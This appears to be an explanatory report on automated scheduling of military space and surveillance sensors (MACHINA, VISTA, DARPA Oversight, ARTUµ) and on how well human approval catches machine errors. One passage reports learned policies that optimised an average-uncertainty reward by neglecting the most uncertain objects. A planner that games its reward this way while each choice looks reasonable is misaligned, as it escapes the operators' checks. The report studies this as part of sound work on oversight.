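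The Space Force does not appear to publish a current figure for daily observations. The nearest substitute is in Ayre's *ATLAS*, an account of the squadron's new catalog software. In about six months, the software generated more than 22.4 million element sets (short lists of numbers describing an object's orbit), or roughly 120,000 a day. This measures observations only indirectly, because software can compute more than one element set from the same observations.

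One pass a day for each of CelesTrak's tracked objects would come to about 32,000 passes, or 22 a minute, but many of those passes involve no real choice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Almanac2025 Space Systems* (2025) reports that the Space Fence, a radar on Kwajalein in the Pacific, can follow up to 500 satellites at once. As early as 2004, fixed detection radars recorded every satellite that crossed their beams, so the center did not give them suffixes. GEODSS, the military's main telescope system for high orbits, has only nine telescopes. Using them usually means choosing between objects, so a person approving their schedule has more to decide.

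### From objective to telescope

MACHINA, the Space Force's prototype planner for a worldwide network of telescopes, combines the central list and the local timeline. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe its design as a chain of increasingly specific instructions.

Scheduling in MACHINA starts with an objective, such as maintaining the catalog or searching for an object, with a start time, an end time and a priority. Software agents break each objective into intents, each of which specifies a target and the constraints on observing it. Each intent produces collection requests, which pair a target with a particular sensor. The scheduler then arranges the requests to maximize a reward function, a formula that scores schedules, while respecting the constraints. The telescopes carry out the resulting schedule.

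For example, an operator might enter a high-priority objective to keep custody of satellite B until Friday. One resulting intent might be to observe B every two hours while it is above the horizon and in sunlight. That intent might produce a dozen collection requests a night for telescopes in Hawaii and Colorado, and these requests compete with those from every other objective.

A person could intervene at any of these stages, but the workload and the available information differ greatly between them. Objectives are few and easy to understand, though other machines can submit them as well as people. Collection requests are numerous, and each one is nearly meaningless without the others. The reward function is configurable and affects every schedule, so whoever sets it may have more influence than the operator who later approves a night's plan.

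### A planner that learns

MACHINA's scheduler optimizes when it makes a schedule. VISTA, which Leiva-Vélez and colleagues presented in September 2026, does most of its optimizing beforehand, by training a neural network on simulated satellites and then fixing its parameters. In use, the network makes each choice with a quick calculation and no further search.

The agents that run the individual sensors all share this network. Each agent sees a state that includes its sensor's position and pointing direction, what the other sensors are doing, and three figures summarizing the whole catalog. The state also includes a shortlist of objects, with 19 numbers for each, such as relative position, uncertainty, time since the last observation and size. In the largest training setup, with 12 sensors and a shortlist of 60, the state comes to 1,232 numbers. Every five seconds, the agent either selects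 one object from the shortlist or holds its sensor's current direction.

The reward in that setup depends on the average uncertainty of the catalog. For each object, the simulator adds the standard deviations of its estimated position in three directions. If *U* is the average of those sums and *U*₀ is the average at the start, the reward at each step is

1 − *U*/*U*₀, but never less than −1.

The reward is 0.75 if the average falls to a quarter of its starting value. All the agents receive the same reward, so none gains by improving its own record in ways that make the catalog worse.

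Average uncertainty can hide a neglected object. Thirty objects that are each uncertain by 2.5 kilometers have almost the same average as 29 objects at 0.5 kilometers and one at 60. During development, when the team used the average-based reward for small catalogs and fixed ground sensors, the resulting policies neglected the most uncertain objects, so the team added terms that penalize high worst-case uncertainty. An operator reviewing the planner's choices one at a time would have had trouble spotting the fault, because each choice was a reasonable look at some other object.

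Leiva-Vélez and colleagues compared VISTA with simple rules (such as choosing the object nobody had observed for longest), a short look-ahead search, and an older kind of learned planner, a recurrent network with a fixed slot for each target. The strongest simple method chose the observation with the greatest expected information gain, meaning the largest expected immediate drop in uncertainty.

With 12 sensors in orbit and 2,000 objects, VISTA reduced average uncertainty to 0.085 kilometers after five simulated hours, compared with 3.4 kilometers for the information-gain method and 12.6 for the older network. With one ground sensor and 30 objects, VISTA took 3.7 hours to reduce average uncertainty to one kilometer, while the other two methods took 5.2 and 5.3 hours. The 12-sensor policy also worked without retraining on catalogs of up to 20,000 objects, although it needed 48 sensors for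 20,000.

These are large gains, but the simulated sky was much simpler than the real one. It left out satellite maneuvers, the Earth's rotation and communication delays, and the planner used the objects' true paths rather than estimates that might be wrong. In the large-scale tests, every permitted observation was equally good. The comparison between methods is still informative because all of them worked under the same conditions, but it provides little evidence of how any of them would respond when satellite A unexpectedly fires its thrusters.

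### Why a learned schedule is harder to check

With the information-gain method, an operator who asks why a telescope is going to B can see how many kilometers of uncertainty a look at B should remove, and that a look at C should remove fewer. The operator can disagree with the estimate or recalculate it. VISTA also scores the objects on its shortlist, but the scores only rank the options for one sensor at one moment. They have no unit, and they depend on the network's memory of earlier steps as well as on the 1,232 inputs.

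Choosing an action for each of twelve sensors every five seconds means 8,640 choices an hour, and a single choice may look pointless because a sensor can need several steps to turn toward its target. There is also no finished schedule for operators to read instead.

The network's internal workings offer limited help in explaining its choices. VISTA uses attention, which weights some inputs more than others. In the one-sensor tests, attention tended to go to objects that were uncertain or that nobody had observed recently. In the larger tests, it was more closely related to how far the sensor had to turn. An interface could turn such patterns into a sentence like "chosen because its position is uncertain", which an operator would probably find convincing, but Leiva-Vélez and colleagues warn that the patterns are correlations and do not establish what caused a choice. Laboratory experiments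 with simulated vehicles have tested whether seeing a planner's reasons improves people's decisions, but those planners could give reasons known to be true.

Wrong inputs can also be hard to detect from the output. In one test, four sensors of two types shared 240 objects. When the researchers swapped the labels identifying each sensor's type in the network's input, the final uncertainty rose by 76%, but the choices would still have looked like ordinary observations. Someone approving them probably could not have found the mistake, even though it would have been easy to find in the equipment records.

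A planner can also do badly when conditions differ from its training. The one-sensor version of VISTA was trained on orbits tilted between 35 and 85 degrees to the equator. When the researchers tested it on a band centered on 150 degrees, where satellites circle against the Earth's rotation, its final uncertainty was 68.8% worse than the information-gain method's. An operator who had seen VISTA do best in every earlier comparison would have had good reason to make the mistake of trusting it on these orbits.

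Testing a learned planner is therefore a better check than reading its choices. A unit can replay past nights, run a simple method alongside the planner for comparison, and count the objects that exceed their allowed uncertainty. VISTA removes impossible or forbidden observations before the network chooses, so a person can verify the list of removed observations without interpreting the network.

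The tests of VISTA left out mission priority, the human contribution that MACHINA's users care most about. VISTA's formula for building the shortlist has a term for priority, but its weight was zero in every reported experiment. Priority was also missing from the reward and from the 19 numbers that describe each object. Raising the weight alone would put an important satellite on the shortlist, but the network would have no information that it was important. A version for military use would need priority among its inputs and in its training.

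### What MACHINA's users asked for

Fitzgerald and colleagues interviewed three groups of current or future MACHINA users. The first, user-developers, tested new features on working telescopes in Hawaii, Colorado and elsewhere. The second, a detachment of the 18th Space Defense Squadron, watched known and emerging threats to important satellites. The third operated the GEODSS telescopes. The paper came out in 2024 but cleared military review in December 2023, so the interviews took place before then.

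Three researchers attended each hour-long interview. They asked people how they did their jobs, when they had had to improvise and what they would want from the software. Team members then reviewed the notes independently and identified 22 "cognitive requirements", meaning things that people and software together must be able to notice, understand or decide. The paper gives examples but not the full list.

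The number of participants is unclear. The text lists eight (three user-developers, four members of the detachment and one GEODSS operator), but the table of participants lists seven, with only three from the detachment. Participants' experience ranged from nine months to 40 years.

One operator emphasized that a person should have final approval before a schedule runs, so that they can adjust it using information from outside the system. This is the study's most direct support for an approval gate. Being able to approve and change a schedule is more useful than having accept and reject buttons beside each telescope movement.

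More interviewees seem to have opposed letting MACHINA set priorities. The paper attributes this view to the interviewees in general but gives no count. One said, "I don't want MACHINA generating priority itself". They objected because priorities depend on outside knowledge, such as political events and changes in the commander's intent.

The requests to set priorities and to approve the final schedule overlap less than they seem to. If an operator learns that a diplomatic crisis has made satellite B more important, raising B's priority applies that knowledge to every later schedule. Rejecting tonight's schedule applies it only once, and only if the operator notices that B has too few observations. Setting priorities can therefore do much of what approval is supposed to do. Final approval is still useful when the news arrives after the planner has finished, or when it cannot be expressed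 as a priority number, such as a request not to be seen watching a certain satellite this week.

Meeting several other requests would give operators more information when they approve a schedule. One interviewee wanted a button that would play a tentative schedule forward, because observations often failed for reasons users could not see. Others wanted to know which objectives were driving the schedule, how confident the planner was and what the risks were. They also wanted an object's history, including its past maneuvers and last observation, and a view of what other sites were scheduling.

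Members of the detachment drew their preferred screen on a whiteboard. A timeline showed an object's past observations, with successful ones in green and failed ones in red, and planned observations to the right. Clicking on an object would bring up the assigned site, its local time, the weather and the object's usual behavior. This screen would have helped the operator in the first section's example judge whether A's maneuver was routine, but it would have revealed the neglect of C only if somebody had opened C's timeline or set an alert for it.

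The detachment wanted to address that problem with alerts. Missed observations are routine, and most can wait until the next opportunity. The operators wanted to mark certain observations as critical, so that an alert would prompt them to assign another sensor if one was missed. They also saw value in a warning after several misses in a row. Joint Commercial Operations, whose staff look for missed observations by hand, wants similar alerts for its own network, but it adds that false alarms must stay low or operators will become complacent. Operators could become complacent about approval requests in the same way.

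Several interviewees asked for shorter timelines, but a planner takes longer when it has to wait for a person's approval. The interviewees did not have to say how much delay they would accept in exchange for making the final decision, and the paper does not report anyone weighing speed against approval.

### What so small a study can support

Long interviews with a few experts are a good way to find needs that designers have overlooked. If one experienced operator explains that a schedule must account for information the software cannot get, that is useful even if nobody else mentions it. The number of people interviewed matters much more for claims about operators in general. If one person asks for final approval and six or seven others aren't quoted on the point, the interviews don't establish whether most Space Force operators want it.

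The sample also leaned toward people close to the project. Three participants tested MACHINA as part of their jobs, only one operated GEODSS telescopes, and the MACHINA program team helped arrange access. The researchers could not make recordings in the secure building where the detachment worked, so they relied on handwritten notes there. Their framework already had a category for tasks that people would not give to a machine without human approval, which made the researchers more likely to hear about such tasks and note them.

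Most of the interviewees had also not yet used the software in their regular work. People who ask for final approval of a beta system may stop reading the schedules after six months of good ones, or become stricter after one bad night. Most importantly, nobody asked the interviewees to judge a mixture of good and flawed schedules, so the study has no hit rate or correct rejection rate. It shows what operators want, but it is not evidence that their approval would catch errors.

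### MACHINA after the interviews

MACHINA has moved beyond the version the interviewees saw, but there is little public evidence of its daily use. In June 2025, Joint Commercial Operations was still developing and testing an integration that would use MACHINA to send out new tasks when events required them and to receive the sensors' responses. The main obstacle was assembling enough sensors that could take such tasks within the cell's budget.

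The best later evidence comes from a 2025 simulation by Harris, Cabello and colleagues, described in *Decisive Mission Analysis Capability*, which connected the same MACHINA software that runs in live deployments to simulated telescopes. In each of 10 runs, an unknown object appeared in low orbit and climbed toward the geostationary belt over roughly 10 hours, as an anti-satellite weapon might. MACHINA started with only a few imprecise observations of the object. The paper describes a closed loop in which the software assigned telescopes, processed their images and assigned them again, with no step for an operator's approval.

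MACHINA scheduled well, arranging an average of 62 collections per run, or about one every 10 minutes. The first came an average of 8.36 minutes after the start. A person could keep up with that rate for a single object. The start is harder, because the first estimate of a new object's orbit soon becomes useless. In nine of the 10 runs, the estimate was never good enough to guide a telescope at an arbitrary site elsewhere. But the telescope that made the first observations could still use it for at least 10 minutes, and sometimes for hours.

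In the least favorable run, that period lasted 10.19 minutes. If the first collection took the average 8.36 minutes to arrive, an operator would have had less than two minutes to notice, understand and accept the proposal. The operator would need to be watching the screen already, because there would be too little time to call someone over. Coder and Holzinger argued in 2013 that some follow-up decisions across the network would come too fast for a person to take part.

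Although the simulated telescopes were pointed at the object, they produced no usable observations while it was in low orbit. It moved so fast that a short exposure risked leaving it too faint to detect, and a long one smeared the background stars, which the software needed to work out where the telescope was pointing. The exposure time might have had to be accurate to hundredths of a second. Harris and colleagues had not expected this, and concluded that radar or more capable telescopes would suit that part of the flight better.

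An operator with final approval would have seen a prompt schedule that aimed suitable telescopes at the right part of the sky, and would very likely have accepted it. Someone with long experience of tracking fast objects might have asked about exposure times, but only if the screen showed them. The developers found the problem by running the whole system and examining the images.

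## How aircraft and satellites are assigned to watch the ground

Most objects in orbit follow predictable paths, so a telescope can find one again after hours without observing it. Ships and trucks are harder to find again because they turn and stop. A ship moving at 20 knots covers 37 kilometers in an hour. Half an hour after its last observation, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,080 square kilometers. After an hour, the circle is about 4,300 square kilometers, because its area increases with the square of the time. If a satellite's picture covers a square 10 kilometers on a side, a picture centered on the ship's last observed position is certain to include the ship only if it is taken within about eight minutes of that observation.

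Waiting one minute for an operator's approval adds about 0.6 kilometers to the radius of the circle where a ship could be. For a single ship, that matters little unless the satellite flies out of view in the meantime. But if hundreds of proposals are waiting for the same operator, the delay can cause the system to lose track of many ships. DARPA's Oversight program and a 2020 Air Force test flight both did not require people to approve individual observations, but people had very different jobs in each.

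### Custody of 1,000 targets

DARPA considers the Oversight program's 1,000 targets too many for individual operators. It also objects that relying on ground-station operators delays the data until it has lost much of its tactical value. Some of that delay probably comes from waiting for a satellite to pass within reach of a ground station, and removing the operator would not shorten that wait. The program intends to run the software on the satellites, which might.

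DARPA's *Oversight Program Aims to Make Space Domain More Tactically Relevant* (2023) calls for algorithms that detect changes in a target's behavior and retask suitable satellites in response. Sandra Erwin of SpaceNews reports a hypothetical case from John Grimes of BAE Systems, one of three companies that DARPA chose for the program's first phase. A satellite detects an unexpected signal from a vessel in a controlled part of the ocean. Its onboard software updates the other satellites in the network and gives priority to continuously tracking the vessel. A camera satellite passing overhead immediately photographs the vessel and identifies it as a fishing boat. A nearby Coast Guard ship then receives the vessel's position and identity and investigates.

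Nobody approves anything between the signal and the message to the Coast Guard. The software decides whether the signal is unexpected, whether the vessel deserves priority, which satellite to retask and what the picture shows. People set the boundaries of the controlled region beforehand, and the Coast Guard crew decides how to respond. If the software were right 95% of the time at each of its four steps (an invented figure) and its mistakes were independent, it would get the whole sequence right about 81% of the time. An approval gate before the retasking could catch a mistake in the first three steps but not a wrong identification, because the satellite would not have taken the picture yet.

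Grimes's case also leaves out what the camera satellite would otherwise have photographed. If it was idle, photographing the fishing boat displaced almost no other work. But if it was due to photograph a missile launcher that nobody had seen for 20 minutes, an operator would need to know that before approving the change.

DARPA's plan for an operator "overseeing at an aggregate level" could mean, for example, a screen that shows 970 of 1,000 targets in custody, with controls for changing priorities. That figure would be the same whether the software kept losing different targets for a few minutes each or had not seen the same 30 for days. An operator would also need a list of the longest gaps and some way to tell which of them matter. Either way, the person decides what the software should follow and judges how well it is doing, while the software chooses the individual observations.

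In the first phase, BAE connected its software to a simulation and demonstrated a custody mission on representative models of satellites and sensors, according to the company's December 2025 announcement, carried by ASDNews as *BAE to Advance Autonomous Space-Based Surveillance Technology for DARPA*. The demonstration is evidence that the software can run such a mission from start to finish. The announcement didn't report how many targets the software followed, how long the gaps in tracking were or what share of identifications were wrong, so it doesn't show how well the software ran the mission.

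DARPA has now given BAE $16 million for Phase 2, after a first-phase contract that Erwin reports was worth $7 million. The company is to test its software on larger constellations, in more complex scenarios and more realistic simulations, and to install it on satellites and at ground stations. In 2023 DARPA expected Phase 2 to last a year and wanted the software ready for spacecraft in orbit by fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, 2026. A year of work starting with the December award would end after that date. The synopsis of Oversight from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, repeats the goal of 1,000 targets but contains no test results.

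### The algorithm that ran a spy plane's radar

On December 15, 2020, a U.S. Air Force U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, took off from Beale Air Force Base in California with an algorithm called ARTUµ on board. ARTUµ was in charge of the sensors and tactical navigation. The pilot flew the plane and worked with ARTUµ on how to use the sensors. During a simulated missile strike, ARTUµ's main job was to find enemy launchers, and the pilot's was to watch for threatening aircraft.

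Both jobs needed the same radar, and ARTUµ decided which would use it. This was sensor allocation at its simplest. ARTUµ was based on µZero, an algorithm that had learned to play chess and Go. The Air Force trained ARTUµ in more than half a million simulated missions, according to Air Force Times' *Artoo, take the wheel*.

Official statements differ in emphasis on how much authority the pilot kept. Will Roper, then the Air Force's acquisition chief, wrote that ARTUµ made the final calls on the radar "with no pilot override", as quoted in The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane’s Sensors*. He also called it the mission commander and "the final decision authority", according to The Hill's *Air Force uses AI on military flight for first time*. But the pilot said in Popular Science's *An AI just copiloted a U-2 spyplane for the very first time*, "For the most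 part, I was still very much the pilot in command."

Both accounts can be true if the pilot commanded the aircraft and ARTUµ commanded the radar. Roper's phrase could still mean either that the pilot could not overrule ARTUµ or that the pilot could but never did. If the pilot could but never did, that would be only weak evidence in ARTUµ's favor, since a pilot may leave a choice alone because it is good or because flying a U-2 takes up all their attention. The Hill reports that ARTUµ received control of the sensors after takeoff, which suggests but does not confirm that somebody could have taken it back.

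In a real war, this pilot would have had an unusually strong reason to object to a bad allocation, because a fighter could approach unnoticed while the radar searched the ground for launchers. A telescope operator who approves a bad schedule is in no danger and may never learn of the mistake. Even a good record of pilots overruling such an algorithm would therefore be a poor guide to how often satellite operators would do so.

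The flight showed that the Air Force could put a learned algorithm in control of a working military radar in the air while a pilot on board did something else, but it provided very little evidence about the algorithm's reliability. The U.S. Air Force's *AI Copilot* describes a specially constructed scenario that set ARTUµ against another computer algorithm. Even a system that fails on 19 missions out of 20 has a 5% chance of completing a single flight without failing. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, testers would need 59 flights in a row without a failure, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Those flights would also have to resemble the missions ARTUµ would face in war.

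### Who may task a satellite

Software that can retask a satellite in seconds is of little use to a commander who lacks the authority to task it. In the United States, that authority depends on who owns the satellite, who pays for the images and what the images are for.

Two intelligence agencies have long divided the work. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) operates the government's reconnaissance satellites and buys most commercial imagery. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyzes imagery and decides whose request goes first. NGA's *Tri Seal Exec Summary* (2023) confirms that NGA also handles tasking for commercial companies under contract with the NRO, ranks the requests and resolves conflicts between them. The Space Force, founded in 2019, wanted a more direct route for military commanders.

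| What watches the ground | Who supplies it | Who decides what it looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Government reconnaissance satellites | NRO | NGA ranks requests from across the government |
| Commercial imaging satellites under NRO contract | Companies, paid by the NRO | NGA ranks the government's requests |
| Quick commercial reports for commanders | Companies, paid mainly by the Space Force | A command asks a question and a company finds or takes the images |
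| Satellites that track moving targets (planned arrangement) | NRO, with Space Force money | Regional commands, each within its own share |

Collins (2026), in *How NRO, NGA & Space Force Finally Settled Their Commercial ISR Dispute*, traces the conflict that followed over commercial purchases and moving targets. The agencies settled most of the dispute over purchases in 2025. The dispute over moving targets matters more for sensor allocation because it concerns who controls the satellites themselves.

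For decades the Air Force tracked vehicles on the ground with the E-8 JSTARS, a radar aircraft it has since retired. Satellites are to take over part of the job. Breaking Defense's *GMTI emerges as new front in Space Force-NGA turf battle* (2024) describes a plan under which the NRO would run the satellites day to day, while Space Force personnel working alongside NRO staff would manage the tasking for commanders. Data could go straight to military ground stations and even to fighter aircraft. A former intelligence official said that NGA felt "completely cut out of the loop".

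The case for direct tasking rests on the growing number of satellites as well as on speed. NGA's ranking system dates from a time when many users competed for a handful of very capable satellites. Kari Bingen, a former Pentagon intelligence official, argued that the old models no longer fit once there are dozens or hundreds of satellites, and that getting satellite data should be as easy as hailing an Uber. In 2023, the Senate Appropriations Committee raised a similar concern, quoted in Defense Daily, that the existing order of priorities "may not best suit Combatant Commander needs".

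NGA replied that it was already "operating at the speed of combat" and made sure that taxpayers paid only once for the same service. A central office can notice that another agency photographed an airfield an hour ago, while a commander in the field may have no way of knowing. A White House official told Breaking Defense that pictures a commander orders directly also have to reach the shared library, because diplomats and analysts need them too, though not as quickly. More satellites reduce these problems but don't remove them, because in a crisis many users will want to watch the same strait.

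Defense Daily's *GMTI Satellites to Launch in Next Year, Preceding AMTI for Space Force* describes a compromise the Space Force had in mind by August 2025. Lieutenant General DeAnna Burt, the service's operations chief, said each regional command would receive a share of satellite capacity and task the satellites within it directly, machine to machine. A central squadron would combine the results and divide the capacity among the regions on behalf of the Joint Staff, the military's senior planning staff. A small Space Force team was already working out procedures with NGA at the agency's headquarters.

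Under that arrangement, people approve shares, and machines handle the requests within each share. Approving shares is a decision about priorities, much like the collection rankings that joint doctrine already leaves to people. Commanders have a reason to be careful with their share, because wasting it on a decoy loses looks that their own command wanted. The arrangement does not protect against a planner that wastes the share without the commander noticing.

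The Space Force activated the central squadron on July 31, 2026, and plans to give it 45 posts in 2027 and 61 in 2028, if the budget allows (Ayre, 2026, *Space Delta 7 Activates 77th Surveillance Squadron*). The squadron is meant to work around the clock with a constellation of hundreds of satellites. Sixty-one people working in shifts probably could not approve every observation, but the announcement does not specify what they will approve.

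*Space Force preps infrastructure, operators for target-tracking mission* (Albon, 2025) says the first satellites built to track ground targets are expected to launch in 2028. The story was corrected after the Space Force supplied a wrong date. *NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission* (Machi, 2026), however, reports that the NRO says its existing network of hundreds of satellites already supports ground moving target indication (GMTI). The NRO (2025) also lists "the opportunity for direct tasking by combatant commands" among that network's benefits, but this doesn't show that commands have tasked it directly.

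### Waiting for an agency and waiting for an operator

The best public figures on delay are from the commercial side of the dispute, although most come from people selling a product or defending a position. In 2024 the Space Force began a $40 million pilot program called Tactical Surveillance, Reconnaissance and Tracking (TacSRT). Under the program, it asked companies questions, such as whether trucks were massing near an air base, and bought their answers.

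In Defense One's *Industry ‘hamstrung’ by Space Force-intel community’s turf war* (2024), Joe Morrison of Umbra, a radar satellite company, said that analysts in a quiet region could wait weeks for a reply to an imagery request sent through the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). Some jobs under the Space Force's TacSRT program went from announcement to mission start in 24 to 72 hours. NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, answered that commanders were not complaining and that his inbox would be full if the agency were failing. Morrison, who had a commercial interest in a faster route, suggested that the inbox was empty because the slow process had discouraged analysts from asking.

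The two routes also delivered different products. General Chance Saltzman, then head of the Space Force, said in May 2025 that TacSRT products would often lack analytical rigor and that using them for targeting would be "a bridge too far". Part of the time saved therefore came from doing less checking. Saltzman was speaking when he and Whitworth signed an agreement on who does what. Breaking Defense's *NGA, Space Force ink accord on responsibilities for buying commercial ISR* (2025) reports that they did not release its text that day.

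Even the faster route developed a long delay, caused by the purchasing process rather than by anyone's authority over satellites. GAO's *National Security Space* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that the Space Force used to buy commercial data with prepaid credits. In May 2024 its lawyers questioned whether it had the authority to do so. The replacement process required a contracting officer to determine that each price was fair and reasonable. Officials expected buying a TacSRT product to take four to six weeks, however urgent it was, although the program's documents call for urgent products in under 72 hours.

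To reduce the delay, officials approved prices by category in December 2025. The cheapest category covers analysis of existing images. The next covers up to 20 new images, with delivery within 72 hours if necessary, and the most expensive covers more than 20, with delivery within 24 hours in an emergency. A purchase that fits a category and stays under its price ceiling no longer needs a separate judgment on price. Space Force officials told GAO that the delay appeared to have eased.

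An operator who spent ten minutes on a proposal would add about 0.2% to a 72-hour turnaround, and far less to one of four weeks. The operator's approval is therefore fairly clearly the shorter one for a new request, and efforts to speed up such requests should start with contracts and agency roles. GAO recommended in 2022 that the Pentagon clarify who acquires commercial imagery, but as of March 2026 the Pentagon had not carried out the recommendation, despite the 2025 agreements.

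Once a command has the right to task a satellite, operator approval becomes a bigger source of delay than agency permission. An agency's permission may cover two weeks of looks at the same ship, so it causes a delay only once, whereas an approval gate delays every look. If a camera satellite will be overhead for another 90 seconds and the operator needs two minutes to approve the look, the operator's review alone is enough to miss it. Collins recounts that Lieutenant General David Miller, who used to lead the Space Force's operations command, said the service would not support "anything that introduces delay" in getting data to commanders. Miller was arguing about agencies, but his objection would apply equally to operator approval.

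None of these sources includes measurements of both delays in the same system, so the comparison uses figures from different programs. Measuring both would require only a log of when each request arrived, each office passed it on, an operator accepted it, and the satellite made the observation.

### Errors, rejections and attacks

Unlike most studies of human approval, the Oversight program and the ARTUµ flight both concern sensor allocation, but they lack measurements. To find Oversight's error rate, testers would need targets whose true positions they knew, such as ships carrying trackers. They could then measure how long the software's position estimate was outside the required accuracy, and count how often it followed the wrong ship after two crossed paths. Following the wrong ship is the worse error for an aggregate display, because the display would still count the target as in custody.

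Neither project can provide a correct rejection rate, because ARTUµ did not submit its radar choices for the pilot's approval and Oversight's operator is meant to watch totals. A better measure for an operator who watches totals is how long they take to notice a fault. Testers could make the software neglect 20 targets and time how long the operator takes to notice. The same test would show how often operators raise false alarms.

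How these systems would perform under attack is the hardest thing to judge from these documents. DARPA wants Oversight to work in contested environments, and ARTUµ's opponent was another algorithm in a prepared scenario. A real enemy would study the software first. In Grimes's example, an enemy who learned that unexpected signals attract cameras could put transmitters on 50 fishing boats and sail them into the controlled region on the night it moved its missile launchers. Each retasking would be a reasonable response to an unexpected signal, so an operator approving them one at a time would probably accept them all. An operator watching the whole network would be more likely to notice the deception, because 50 such signals in one night would look strange.

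## Laboratory tests of people approving machine-made vehicle assignments

Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have measured the correct rejection rate several times. This rate is missing for both Oversight and the ARTUµ flight. In the experiments, people approved or overruled software's choice of an unmanned vehicle to search an area, usually with half a minute or less to decide. This is the closest laboratory match to approving a sensor allocation, but the participants were mostly students choosing between only two vehicles.

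### One mission, step by step

Each mission starts with a map showing a search area and two vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water. Each vehicle has numbers for its time to arrive, ease of discovery and fuel use, and lower is better for all three. A separate window gives each number a weight, such as 80%, 10% and 10% on an easy mission or 40%, 40% and 20% on a hard one. The map also shows four conditions, such as rain. A condition changes one of a vehicle's numbers by a stated amount, but only if it lies on the vehicle's route.

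A program called the Recommender labels one vehicle Plan A and the other Plan B. The participant accepts Plan A or switches to Plan B before time runs out, then immediately learns whether the Recommender was correct and whether their own choice was correct.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose arrival time has a weight of 80%. An aircraft would arrive in 20 minutes and a ground vehicle in 24, but a storm on the aircraft's route adds 10 minutes, so the ground vehicle is the better choice. If the Recommender misses the storm, it will propose the aircraft. All its mistakes come from missing a condition, miscalculating the effect of one, or doing both on the same mission.

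With low transparency, the participant sees little of the Recommender's reasoning beyond the weight it gave each number. With high transparency, they also see which vehicle it rated better on each measure, and bar charts of the scores it calculated. Symbols above each bar show which conditions the Recommender took into account. In the example, the storm symbol would be missing above the aircraft's bar, but the participant would notice only by comparing the chart with the map. On some missions the Recommender makes a mistake too small to change the answer, so rejecting its advice at the first sign of an error is a poor strategy.

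### More information and more agreement

In their 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues gave 131 students 200 missions each, with a limit of 25 seconds per mission. The Recommender's advice was wrong on a quarter of the missions. About half the students also saw a label showing the Recommender's confidence level.

| What the students saw | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) | Average time for a correct decision |
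|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency, no label | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | −0.23 | 11.9 seconds |
| High transparency, no label | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | −0.40 | 10.7 seconds |
| Low transparency, with label | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | −0.27 | 11.4 seconds |
| High transparency, with label | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | −0.39 | 10.7 seconds |

High transparency made the students better at telling good advice from bad (a higher *d′*), but nearly all the gain came from accepting more of the good advice. They still accepted more than a quarter of the bad advice, and they had a stronger tendency to agree (a more negative criterion). A military buyer could truthfully say that operators used such a planner more accurately when it showed its reasoning, even though they approved almost as many bad proposals as before.

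Human approval still improved the results. The Recommender alone would have been right on 75% of missions, while the rates in the table imply that the students were right on just over 82% with low transparency and just over 86% with high. However, the students had been right about 83% of the time on 20 practice missions with no advice, though this comparison is loose because they were still learning the task then.

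Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues compared decisions made with and without a recommendation in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, and found that recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate. Participants seemed to study the additional information more closely when they had no recommendation, but it improved their decisions only when they had one. Hiding a planner's proposal until the operator has studied the situation may therefore increase the operator's attention without improving the decision.

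In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues published two further experiments, with 73 and 88 student participants, in which the advice was right 80% of the time. In the first, high transparency raised the hit rate from 88% to 92%. The correct rejection rate did not improve. It was lowest when the display always included the extra information, although that difference could be due to chance. The criterion moved from −0.30 to −0.48, a clear shift toward agreement. In the second experiment, high transparency again raised the hit rate and made correct decisions faster, but it did not reliably change the correct rejection rate.

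Each participant saw only about ten wrong recommendations in each condition, so a single extra mistake changed their correct rejection rate by about ten percentage points. A modest improvement could easily go unnoticed. The pooled analysis in the 2025 paper is stronger evidence because it combines six experiments and gives more weight to those with more precise results. On average, higher transparency raised hit rates, sensitivity and trust, made correct decisions faster and reduced perceived workload. It also increased the tendency to agree with recommendations and did not improve correct rejection rates.

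All six experiments used the same task or a very similar one, so this pattern may depend on how the task presents information. An earlier vehicle experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, cited in the 2024 paper, had a worse result, with higher transparency reducing both correct rejections and sensitivity. Two American experiments had better results. According to the review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, participants in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones when they had more information. Stowers and colleagues found a higher share of correct responses in a similar task, but that measure combines correct acceptances and correct rejections.

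The American researchers also tested statements about uncertainty in the environment, for example, that it was unclear how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Such a statement draws attention to a particular input. A telescope operator might similarly find a note that tomorrow's cloud forecast is doubtful more useful than a chart of everything the planner considered. This focus could be one reason for the better results, but the tasks and displays also differed in other ways.

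### Getting people to check

People might read information more carefully when they ask for it than when it is always on the screen. The 2025 experiments tested this by letting participants choose high transparency for each mission. They chose it on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, even though it appeared without delay and added little clutter. Twelve of the 73 students in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never chose it. In the first experiment, participants tended to ask for the information on missions they had rated as harder, so their choices were not careless. But their decisions were no more accurate when they had the choice than with either fixed display.

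If an approval screen hides the planner's reasoning behind a button, operators are therefore likely to leave it unread for many proposals. They would be especially likely not to check a proposal that looks easy but rests on a wrong fact, because nothing about it prompts them to press the button.

Higher stakes have had mixed effects. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, used financial incentives to make some decisions riskier than others. Participants could pay to check the automated advice with a calculator. On high-risk decisions, they checked more often and were more likely to reject wrong advice. Increased transparency made them check less, perhaps because an explained recommendation already seems checked, and did not make their decisions more accurate. The first of the 2025 experiments also offered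 a bonus that fell more for mistakes on high-risk missions, but the stakes affected neither accuracy nor how often participants asked for more information.

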